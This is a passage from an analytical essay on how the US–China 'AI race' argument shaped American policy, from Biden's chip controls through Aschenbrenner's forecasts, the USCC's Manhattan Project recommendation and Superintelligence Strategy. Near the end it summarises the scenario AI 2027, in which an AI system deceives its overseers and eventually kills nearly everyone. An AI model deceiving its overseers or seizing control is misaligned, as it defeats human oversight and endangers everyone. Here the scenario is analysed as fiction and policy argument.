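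The dates support Buchanan on the original controls, which came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT. AGI was also already a familiar idea. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan held a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, with scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars and possibly AGI. But ChatGPT may well have influenced the later rules. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that large language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard".

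In that interview, he said he had made policy on the assumption that AGI might come within a couple of years, but he did not think it certain even by 2030. The National Security Memorandum on AI that Biden issued in October 2024 shows the same mixture of urgency and caution, at least in Sullivan's description. It addressed slow adoption, which is a problem whether or not AGI is coming. It told the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments that the United States led at the frontier but was slow to use AI for national security, and that they had to move faster.

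Officials apparently spoke more bluntly in private. Two days before Biden left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with his senior team had come back to China, and that they calculated every move to stop China from getting ahead in AI. "Nothing else matters, they basically said," the column wrote, loosely paraphrasing several anonymous people. It also reported that the officials talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs, and that Sullivan wanted Trump to seek a global framework on AI with Xi Jinping. The column is good evidence that China dominated the administration's thinking about AI, but weak evidence that officials cared about nothing else.

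When a reporter asked Sullivan that week to name the greatest threat to national security, he pointed to the speed at which AI would transform the world rather than to China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

Much of the case for the controls depends on timing. Chip controls give the United States a lead for some years, until China can make comparable chips. If AI becomes decisive within those years, even a temporary lead could matter a great deal. If it doesn't, the United States may have given up sales and pushed China to build its own industry for a modest benefit. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) similarly argues that the former Biden officials' objections to Trump's chip sales depend on superintelligence being near. It also claims that progress had levelled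 off, which was a poor reading of the evidence in February 2026 and looks worse now. The argument about timing is better, although Sullivan could reply that a lead in AI short of superintelligence also has military value.

### Democracy, autocracy and talks with Beijing

Biden's officials often described the contest as one between political systems. At NSCAI's summit in July 2021, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan (2021) warned of surveillance networks that punish people at scale, automated disinformation, and rivals using their hold on supply chains to coerce others. He called these "the stakes of systemic rivalry". Announcing the October 2022 controls, Assistant Commerce Secretary Thea Kendler said American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation". In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that discussed Sullivan's September speech, Lamb (2022)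 wrote that the new US security strategy reflected an "ideological Cold War mentality".

In practice, a country's political system mattered less than these speeches imply. Sullivan was willing to sell advanced chips to Gulf monarchies and rejected regime change in China as an American goal. When Labenz asked why China should be treated differently, Sullivan talked mainly about power. He said China was the only country with both the capacity and the ambition to overtake the United States. He cited its subsidised exports, its pressure on American basketball officials over a comment about Hong Kong, its military build-up and the malware American officials had found in US infrastructure.

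The Biden administration also negotiated with China on AI while trying to stay ahead of it. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials and experts from both sides met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first of these talks. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the session produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified risks that needed more work. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

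NSCAI had proposed such a pledge in 2021. Almost nobody argues for letting software launch nuclear weapons, yet the sentence took a year to negotiate. Sullivan attributes the delay to Chinese suspicion of American risk-reduction proposals and to Beijing's need to distance itself from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. Sullivan is defending his own diplomacy, and Chinese officials might give a different account.

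People disagree about whether chip controls and such talks can coexist for long. Labenz compared the controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. If Chinese leaders believe that AI is the new oil and that Washington means to cut them off, they might decide they have to act before it is too late. Sullivan replied that people who make this argument often also say the controls don't work, and that he saw no sign of China preparing for war over chips. China's response in those years supports him, since it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, but kept talking to Washington. Sullivan told The Wire China that the small yard was partly meant to encourage such a response by showing Beijing that Washington could go further and was choosing not to.

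Sullivan was less consistent about how the competition would end. In the same podcast, he said he would like the United States to "win that race" to powerful AI, but also that there would be no final state in which one side wins and the other loses. Both can be true if the first country to build such a system gains an advantage that its rival can live with. People who expect the advantage to be strategically decisive do not believe a rival could live with it. When Labenz asked whether both countries would have to give up seeking a decisive advantage, Sullivan said it was too soon for declarations either way.

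## 2023–2024: China in Congress and in fights over AI regulation

While the Biden administration cited China to justify export restrictions, technology companies were citing it to argue against restrictions at home. They had started doing so well before ChatGPT. On 10 April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which kinds of regulation would do no good. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook’s biggest problems*, Zuckerberg answered that companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but that American firms had to be free to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

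VentureBeat thought this was reasonable. The Chinese face recognition company SenseTime had just raised $600 million, and its rival Face++ had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a contest the year before. But the article also repeated the futurist Amy Webb's forecast that China would surpass the rest of the world in AI by the end of 2018, which did not happen. Congress never passed a law on face recognition. Facebook shut down its own system in 2021, after a costly lawsuit in Illinois, and American companies continued to lead in AI.

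### From antitrust to AI

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gathered similar cases in *US-China AI Race*. The paper argues that people in industry and national security used talk of a race to resist antitrust and privacy laws and to win public money for large-scale AI.

Its fullest evidence is on antitrust. A photographer at the 2018 hearing took a picture of Zuckerberg's notes, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said in 2019 that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of House antitrust bills. The group objected, among other things, that the bills would limit mergers by American firms but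 not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials then made much the same case in a letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

AI Now quotes a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce who objected to a federal privacy bill in 2022 because the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". It also cites Zuckerberg's answer to Hatch as a warning against consent rules, which is a little unfair because Zuckerberg had just endorsed special consent.

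AI Now put these events in a timeline to show how the race grew from "a sporadic talking point" into an idea backed by institutions. Its best example is from October 2021, when Eric Schmidt's think tank took over from NSCAI.

All this is good evidence that companies used the argument and had a stake in it, but much weaker evidence that it worked. The antitrust and privacy bills failed in 2022, but their opponents had other objections too, and the privacy bill ran into trouble partly because it would have overridden California's law. AI Now itself points out that Biden rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 executive order, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China was also fining Alibaba and Tencent under its antitrust law in those years, which weakened the claim that Beijing left its big companies alone.

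### Do rules hand China the lead?

After ChatGPT, people applied the same reasoning to AI itself. They argued that regulation would hand China the lead, because rules slow American companies down and Chinese companies have no such rules. Schmidt had said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

China's internet regulator began drafting binding rules on algorithms in 2021, and three sets were in force two years later, so the claim that China had no rules was wrong.

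| Chinese rules on | In force from | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | register influential algorithms with the regulator; let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | label generated images and video that could mislead; "dispel rumors" spread with the product |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could sway opinion; uphold "core socialist values" |

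In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) described Beijing as leading the way in regulating AI and thought regulators elsewhere could learn from it. But Chinese officials were also thinking about competition. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have held developers responsible for the truth of their training data. The final version, published in July, required them only to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted research and products not offered to the public. Beijing regulated more than Washington did, but it seems to have softened its rules when they threatened its own industry.

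Whether rules slow American companies depends on the rule. A requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities is a very different burden from a requirement to verify all its training data. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight to stay ahead. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. That research is a loose guide to AI, where a delay of a few months matters more than it does for a power station.

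The last step depends on the size of the lead. Suppose safety tests delay every new American model by two months. If Chinese laboratories are two years behind, the lead falls to 22 months and stays there, because the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. If they are three months behind, only one month is left. The delay could grow, however, if each model helps to build its successor and the tests hold up that work too. The policy essay *Regulate or Compete?* treats the size of the lead as one of two questions to settle, along with whether the risks justify rules that might slow innovation.

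In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that the US lead over China was large. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had advertised a model with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it had combined several models to reach that number. Baidu had launched its competitor to ChatGPT with recorded demonstrations. Of the Chinese models whose chips Toner, Xiao and Ding could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones.

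Helen Toner and her colleagues also thought censorship was a serious handicap for Chinese developers. Developers had only crude ways to control what a chatbot says, so keeping it off forbidden subjects made it less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Toner and her colleagues concluded that Congress could regulate from a position of strength, and compared the fear of China to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, neither of which existed. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the essay's first example of this fear was a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

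Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the opposite case the same month in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it, and that the West should therefore develop it as fast as possible. He proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." He wasn't responding to Toner and her co-authors, and he offered little evidence about who was ahead. He also attacked large AI companies that asked for regulation, because he suspected they wanted a government-protected cartel.

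In *Foreign Affairs*, Toner and her co-authors estimated that China trailed by "years, not months", but within two years "months" was closer to the truth. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. An opponent of regulation could fairly say that their case had relied on a large lead that was about to disappear.

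American regulation can't have caused the gap with China to narrow, because Congress passed no general AI law in those years, while Chinese developers caught up under three sets of binding rules. This suggests that domestic regulation mattered less to the gap than talent, chips and the spread of ideas. It doesn't prove that rules are harmless, because the Chinese rules mostly didn't restrict research and nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without them.

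Abiri draws a different lesson from the same narrowing. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, it isn't worth giving up lasting safeguards for it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. OpenAI, for example, was a small laboratory when it overtook Google by building on Google's published research. They accept that an American lead is worth having, and ask only that governments weigh that benefit against the drawbacks, as they do with drugs or cars. Critics of the race argument have therefore defended regulation both because the lead is large and because it is fleeting, and although either defence can work alone, the two are incompatible.

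### The House Select Committee

The House of Representatives created a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 10 January 2023, three days after Kevin McCarthy became Speaker. The vote was 365 to 65. All the opponents were Democrats, but 146 Democrats voted in favour, according to The Hill's *House easily passes resolution to create bipartisan China select committee*. Under the resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023), the committee could investigate and make recommendations but had no power over legislation. The resolution covered China's "economic, technological, and security progress" and did not mention AI.

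McCarthy told the House that one of the greatest worries about the future was "that we fall behind Communist China". James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for the committee but worried that it would favour military answers, distract from problems elsewhere, and encourage hatred of people of Asian origin.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took up AI at a hearing on 26 July 2023, recorded in its *Commanding Heights* (2023). Its chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, said the United States had won the Cold War partly by controlling advanced technology, and compared China to a burglar who keeps returning to an unlocked house. He was starker about AI at a hearing he chaired for another committee, where, WisPolitics reported, he said China would probably use AI "for evil" if it won that part of the competition, while the West had "at least" the chance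 of using it for good.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, listed AI among the "must-win technologies" that would largely decide the global contest for the rest of the century. He contrasted an American system that would use AI mainly to make workers more productive with a Chinese one that used it to watch critics of the government. He said that, by a Chinese university's count, about 60 percent of the world's top AI researchers were in the United States and 12 percent in China. He also said that 37 percent of the money Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2022 came from deals that included at least one American investor. That figure counts the whole of each deal, however little the American put in, so it is less alarming than it sounds.

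The evidence for Chinese abuses was stronger. Krishnamoorthi named Intellifusion, a company Washington had blacklisted for using AI to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. An American venture capital firm appeared to have invested in it. Lindsay Gorman, a former Biden official, testified that Chinese chatbots had to follow strict censorship rules, which made it hard to believe that Chinese AI companies were unregulated.

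In December the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) reported that the United States was "falling behind in the race for leadership in certain critical technologies". It mainly recommended tightening controls on technology and investment, funding research and attracting foreign talent. The committee was not campaigning against AI regulation, and Krishnamoorthi had counted the ability to "responsibly regulate AI" among America's strengths. The committee later gave AI much more attention, with a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2025 and another in April 2026 on how China acquires chips and models.

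### Senators who wanted rules

In the Senate, people who wanted AI rules cited China about as readily as those who didn't. Altman argued both sides at a hearing on 16 May 2023. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows him suggesting that the government license and test models above some level of capability, and saying that AI had to be developed with democratic values, so "US leadership is critical". He also warned of "a peril" in regulation, which might slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" make faster progress. The positions are compatible if licences apply only to a few very capable models, though Andreessen would have said that such licences suit the companies that already have those models.

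Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, thought safeguards would help the United States lead the world, because people wouldn't accept a technology they didn't trust. Senator Chris Coons worried that models built in China would promote a Chinese "point of view", according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023).

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, used the race with China to argue for regulating AI rather than against it. In a speech that June, he warned that if the United States didn't set norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party might. His argument assumes that other countries copy the rules of whoever writes them first, which is at least as uncertain as the claim that regulation makes a country lose its lead.

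Schumer held nine closed forums between September and December 2023. At the first, he asked executives including Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk whether the government should have a role in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand, but they didn't agree on what that role should be. The roadmap that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024 left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. It was specific about money, endorsing NSCAI's old target of $32 billion a year. AI Now and other groups complained that the senators had been much clearer about spending than about protecting the public.

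Some supporters of AI regulation presented it as part of the contest with China. In October 2023, Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, Shen and Kessler said his order reflected privacy, civil rights and free speech, while Chinese rules reflected obedience to authority. In *ARI Urges Renewal of House CCP Committee*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, urged the House to keep its China committee and said that closing it "would be a gift to Beijing". People worried about China listened to supporters who argued this way, but these supporters also accepted that AI policy should be judged by its effect on the rivalry.

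### California's SB 1047

Congress passed no law regulating AI, and the main fight moved to California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and protect them from theft. The bill was meant to prevent disasters such as attacks that killed large numbers of people or did at least $500 million in damage.

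OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm all opposed the bill. Most of the campaign was about start-ups, academic research and open-weight models. OpenAI made a milder form of the race argument in an August letter to Wiener. The company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because they affected national security and American competitiveness. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions.

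Supporters also made a security argument. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven and then the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the bill. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, said that an adversary's theft of a powerful model would endanger everyone, and welcomed the requirement to guard against it. This was probably the best China-related argument for regulation, because it addressed a specific way the United States could lose its lead. A company in a hurry has little reason to spend months securing a model that will soon be out of date.

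Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, whether or not their uses were risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He did not mention China in his veto message, so the veto is poor evidence that the race argument decided the outcome. Companies had other reasons to oppose the bill, and Newsom had reasons to keep them in California.

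The argument lasted longer in Washington. On 17 December 2024, a bipartisan House task force published 273 pages of proposals on AI. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described them as focused on "the global race for leadership in AI innovation". In May 2025, the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Backers of the measure said the country would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law.

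## 2024: Forecasts of an AGI race and calls for a Manhattan Project

The fights over regulation had mostly concerned existing AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), which forecast AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He wrote that the United States would be in an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party if it was lucky, and in an all-out war if it was not.

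Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) repeats his account that the company dismissed him that spring after he sent its board a memo about security. Fortune (2025) compared his purpose to that of the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner also stood to gain financially if other people came to share his forecast, though he would lose money if it was wrong. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that he was investing in AI. By October 2025, his hedge fund managed about $1.5 billion.

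### From a trend line to a government project

Aschenbrenner began, in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The compute used to train leading models had roughly tripled every year for about fifteen years. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together the two trends multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year. The growth in training compute is well measured. The estimate for algorithms is fairly solid for image recognition between 2012 and 2021 but rougher for language models, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods.

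He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, much as it had between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. The trend would give only 10,000-fold growth over the four years he named, but about 100,000-fold if counted from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

Aschenbrenner relied on judgement to predict ability from compute. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of that size could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job, which was his test for AGI. No scale shows that the jump from high-school student to researcher is the same size as the jump from preschooler to high-school student. He also counted on "unhobbling", meaning improvements such as letting a model use a computer or think at length before answering, which he admitted were hard to quantify. He said that the error bars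 were large and that progress might stall when developers ran out of internet text.

The rest of the argument depends on assumptions. Aschenbrenner thought hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do AI research, make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and so produce superintelligence. This might not happen if, for instance, the copies had too few chips for their experiments.

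In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. He estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argued that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage. He thought that even a few months might be decisive, and that the leader could probably find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. The Gulf War provides no evidence for the claim about nuclear forces, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

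The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues nearly the opposite. It puts the American lead in 2026 at three to seven months and calls this militarily meaningless, because armed forces take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. The argument is persuasive for present models. Aschenbrenner could answer that a superhuman hacker might shut down an enemy's forces without anyone retraining an army, but that answer depends on superintelligence, which the earlier steps of his argument assume rather than establish.

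China's part in the race was also a forecast. He wrote in his introduction that "the AGI race has begun", but he rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. He also wrote that the Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that its leaders did not yet believe AGI was close and would decide their country's power. He expected them to change their minds once they saw what American companies were building, so the American effort would help to bring China into the race.

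If Beijing joined the race, Aschenbrenner thought it could compete. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and over a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. Above all, he thought it could steal American research. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He had good evidence that China steals technology, including the recent arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google, and he described very lax security at the laboratories. But he had no evidence that Beijing had obtained these particular secrets. On that point he cited only the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "assumption" that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research.

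Aschenbrenner's remedy was a government AGI project, which he expected by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, he described the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merging, Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He said this need not mean literal nationalisation, and compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He called his main claim descriptive rather than normative, although he also wrote in the chapter that the project was "the only sane one" of the available options.

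Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead partly for the sake of safety. He thought a two-year lead would let it pause for six months when its models began to behave strangely, whereas with a two-month lead it would press on whatever the danger. He considered an early treaty with China hopeless because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He proposed waiting until it was clear that the United States would win, then offering China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. This plan depends heavily on how China would behave before then, and Aschenbrenner himself noted that a country about to fall permanently behind would have a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centres.

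### The forecasts by late 2026

Few people who use the race narrative have made as many dated predictions as Aschenbrenner. His predictions about technology and money were mostly right, but those about governments have mostly been wrong so far.

| What Aschenbrenner expected in June 2024 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Models would learn to think at length about a problem instead of answering at once | OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024 |
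| Within a generation or two, models would master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions on which the best model scored about 60% and experts about 80% | By May 2026 GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3% |
| The world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, not all of it for AI |
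| Power would limit new data centres more than chips, and natural gas could supply it | Waits for large gas turbines reached six years; Meta ordered ten gas plants for one planned site |
| American laboratories would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 | Nobody has publicly shown such a theft; the best Chinese models are some months behind |
| The laboratories would merge into a government project by 2027 or 2028, with trillions from Congress | By May 2026 there was no merger and no such money |

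The forecast does not expect AGI until the end of 2027, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the forecast looks much more accurate than many critics expected. Lawfare objected that AI researchers in surveys gave even odds of automating work like their own by around 2060, a date that now looks far too late. Lawfare's broader point still holds, because the right policy on both a crash programme and chip controls depends heavily on when AGI arrives.

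The forecast about theft is hard to check because successful spying may never become public. But Chinese developers may not have needed to steal secrets. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after o1 and published a description of its methods.

Washington has done several things Aschenbrenner warned against. It loosened chip controls. He had also wanted the big data centres kept out of the Gulf monarchies, but in November 2025 Washington authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to an Emirati and a Saudi company, according to the review *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The same review concludes that forecasts with specific dates work better for computing and energy than for political coalitions. That seems right, and it matters for the race narrative because his argument about China was political. Beijing has not announced the all-out AGI effort he expected. One reader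 of *How did Leo do* (2026), another review of his forecasts, thought he had done well except perhaps on the race with China, "a central part of his thesis".

### Altman's coalition and Amodei's entente

Two heads of AI companies made related arguments in the months after the essay. On 25 July 2024, Sam Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* that who will control AI was the "urgent question of our time". As Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, he presented a choice between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. His evidence about the rivals was from 2017. He cited Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world and China's goal of leading in AI by 2030.

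Altman asked for better security at data centres and laboratories, much more computing and power infrastructure, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He told Axios (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" and that Washington was not yet serious enough. Fourteen months earlier he had suggested to senators that the government license the most powerful models, but now he mostly wanted its help. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found his requests more detailed than before, with an undertone that the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI needed enormous data centres whatever China did, and Altman had reportedly cited a Chinese threat when seeking public money in 2017. Some of his requests, particularly better security, would be sensible even if his motives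 were purely commercial.

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about curing diseases and reducing poverty. In a section on peace, he said his "current guess" was an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, grow quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it, which he called the carrot. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest.

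All three men wanted the democracies to lead, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. Aschenbrenner thought no private company should control superintelligence, Altman wanted the government to clear the way for companies, and Amodei said little about who would run the laboratories. They also wanted the lead for different reasons. Altman wrote mainly about values and economic benefits, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner both wanted military superiority. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats Amodei's "robust" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive" as versions of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, though neither uses that term. Altman said the United States would have to talk to China about norms throughout. The other two expected a bargain with Beijing only after it had lost or could see that it would.

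Later that month, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. His main reason was that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the likely winner of a race would be the AI. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also took that danger seriously, but thought a lead would allow time to deal with it. The two sides therefore disagree about how hard AI is to control and whether a country in the lead would slow down. History mostly supports Tegmark on the second question, because countries and companies that are ahead have seldom slowed down.

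### The USCC's first recommendation

The comparison with the atomic bomb entered official advice to Congress on 19 November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body, published its annual report. In the first of its 32 recommendations, as quoted by MeriTalk, the commission asked lawmakers to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" with the aim of "racing to" AGI and obtaining it. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* presented the commission's advice as Congress's own position.

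The USCC defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is more demanding than Aschenbrenner's, since an automated AI researcher would not have to be the best in the world at anything. The proposed programme looked less like the original Manhattan Project than its name suggests, because the companies doing the work would stay private. The commission wanted the government to sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the work the highest priority for scarce supplies.

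The phrase "racing to" AGI implies that another country is also trying to build it. The commission wrote that the US and China were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology, but it was referring to emerging technologies in general, not to AGI. China's 2030 target was also for AI in general. The journalist Garrison Lovely's main complaint, in The Obsolete Newsletter, was the lack of evidence that China was trying to build AGI. He accused the commission of calling for "a militarized race to build superintelligent AI based on threadbare evidence".

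Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, defended the recommendation by telling Reuters that history shows countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reason to want AGI first, but it doesn't answer Lovely's objection, because it would apply equally if China had no such programme.

Helberg could have found a better defence in the history of the Manhattan Project. American leaders feared a German bomb and did not wait for proof of one. The Allies established only late in the war that Germany was nowhere near building one. Someone who thinks AGI would be as dangerous in Chinese hands can argue that this caution was right. But the same history shows that a government can race to build a weapon, and succeed, when its rival has hardly started.

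It is also unclear how much a government programme would have added. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, by the end of 2027 rather than the end of the decade. Its annual cost, as a share of the economy, would be lower than NASA's during the Apollo programme. Pooling existing chips alone would gain about a year. But Aschenbrenner put peak spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today, and four American companies now plan to spend several times that in a single year on their own initiative. By 2026 the American effort did not lack money, so the case for a government project rested more on security and on pooling chips.

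### Sabotage, "AI 2027" and the Genesis Mission

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, one of the best-known advocates of racing China, opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. He had chaired the commission that said in 2021 that America "must win". His coauthors on *Superintelligence Strategy* were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such a project assumes China would watch quietly while the United States acquired the means to dominate it, and that China would more likely try to stop the project.

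Hendrycks and his co-authors expected rivals to begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, they might attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Because each side could do this to the other, neither could safely rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought the two countries could build some stability on it. In 2020 Schmidt and Graham Allison had written that they could find no equivalent of that doctrine for AI.

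The three objected to a rush for a monopoly but still wanted the United States to compete. They favoured making more chips at home, adopting AI in the military and keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has weak points. A government can tell when missiles are flying, but it may not know how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence, so it could attack too early or too late. Sabotage might only delay a project, and a strike on a data centre could start the war that the doctrine is supposed to prevent. Chinese leaders would also have to believe in superintelligence before they took such risks, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner doubted that they did.

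*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) said that all the frontier laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and cited the USCC's recommendation as one of several calls for the government to help secure them. Like Aschenbrenner, it treated spying and sabotage as reasons for the state to step in, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought a national project would make sabotage more likely. Both views could be right, since a project can protect its computers better and also give a rival a more alarming target.

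The following month a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a story about the race. The group was led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, and included Scott Alexander. *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI agents might take over AI research and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many elements of Aschenbrenner's account reappear. Beijing belatedly gathers its researchers and chips in one place, and Chinese spies steal the leading American model. The Americans then find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, when China is only a couple of months behind.

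The story has two endings. In one, officials and executives decide they cannot risk a pause, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down, pool the country's compute and still stay ahead. The story is fiction and not evidence of what governments would do, but it shows how fear of a rival could lead well-informed people to ignore a warning. The happier ending also depends on the country having enough of a lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner had argued.

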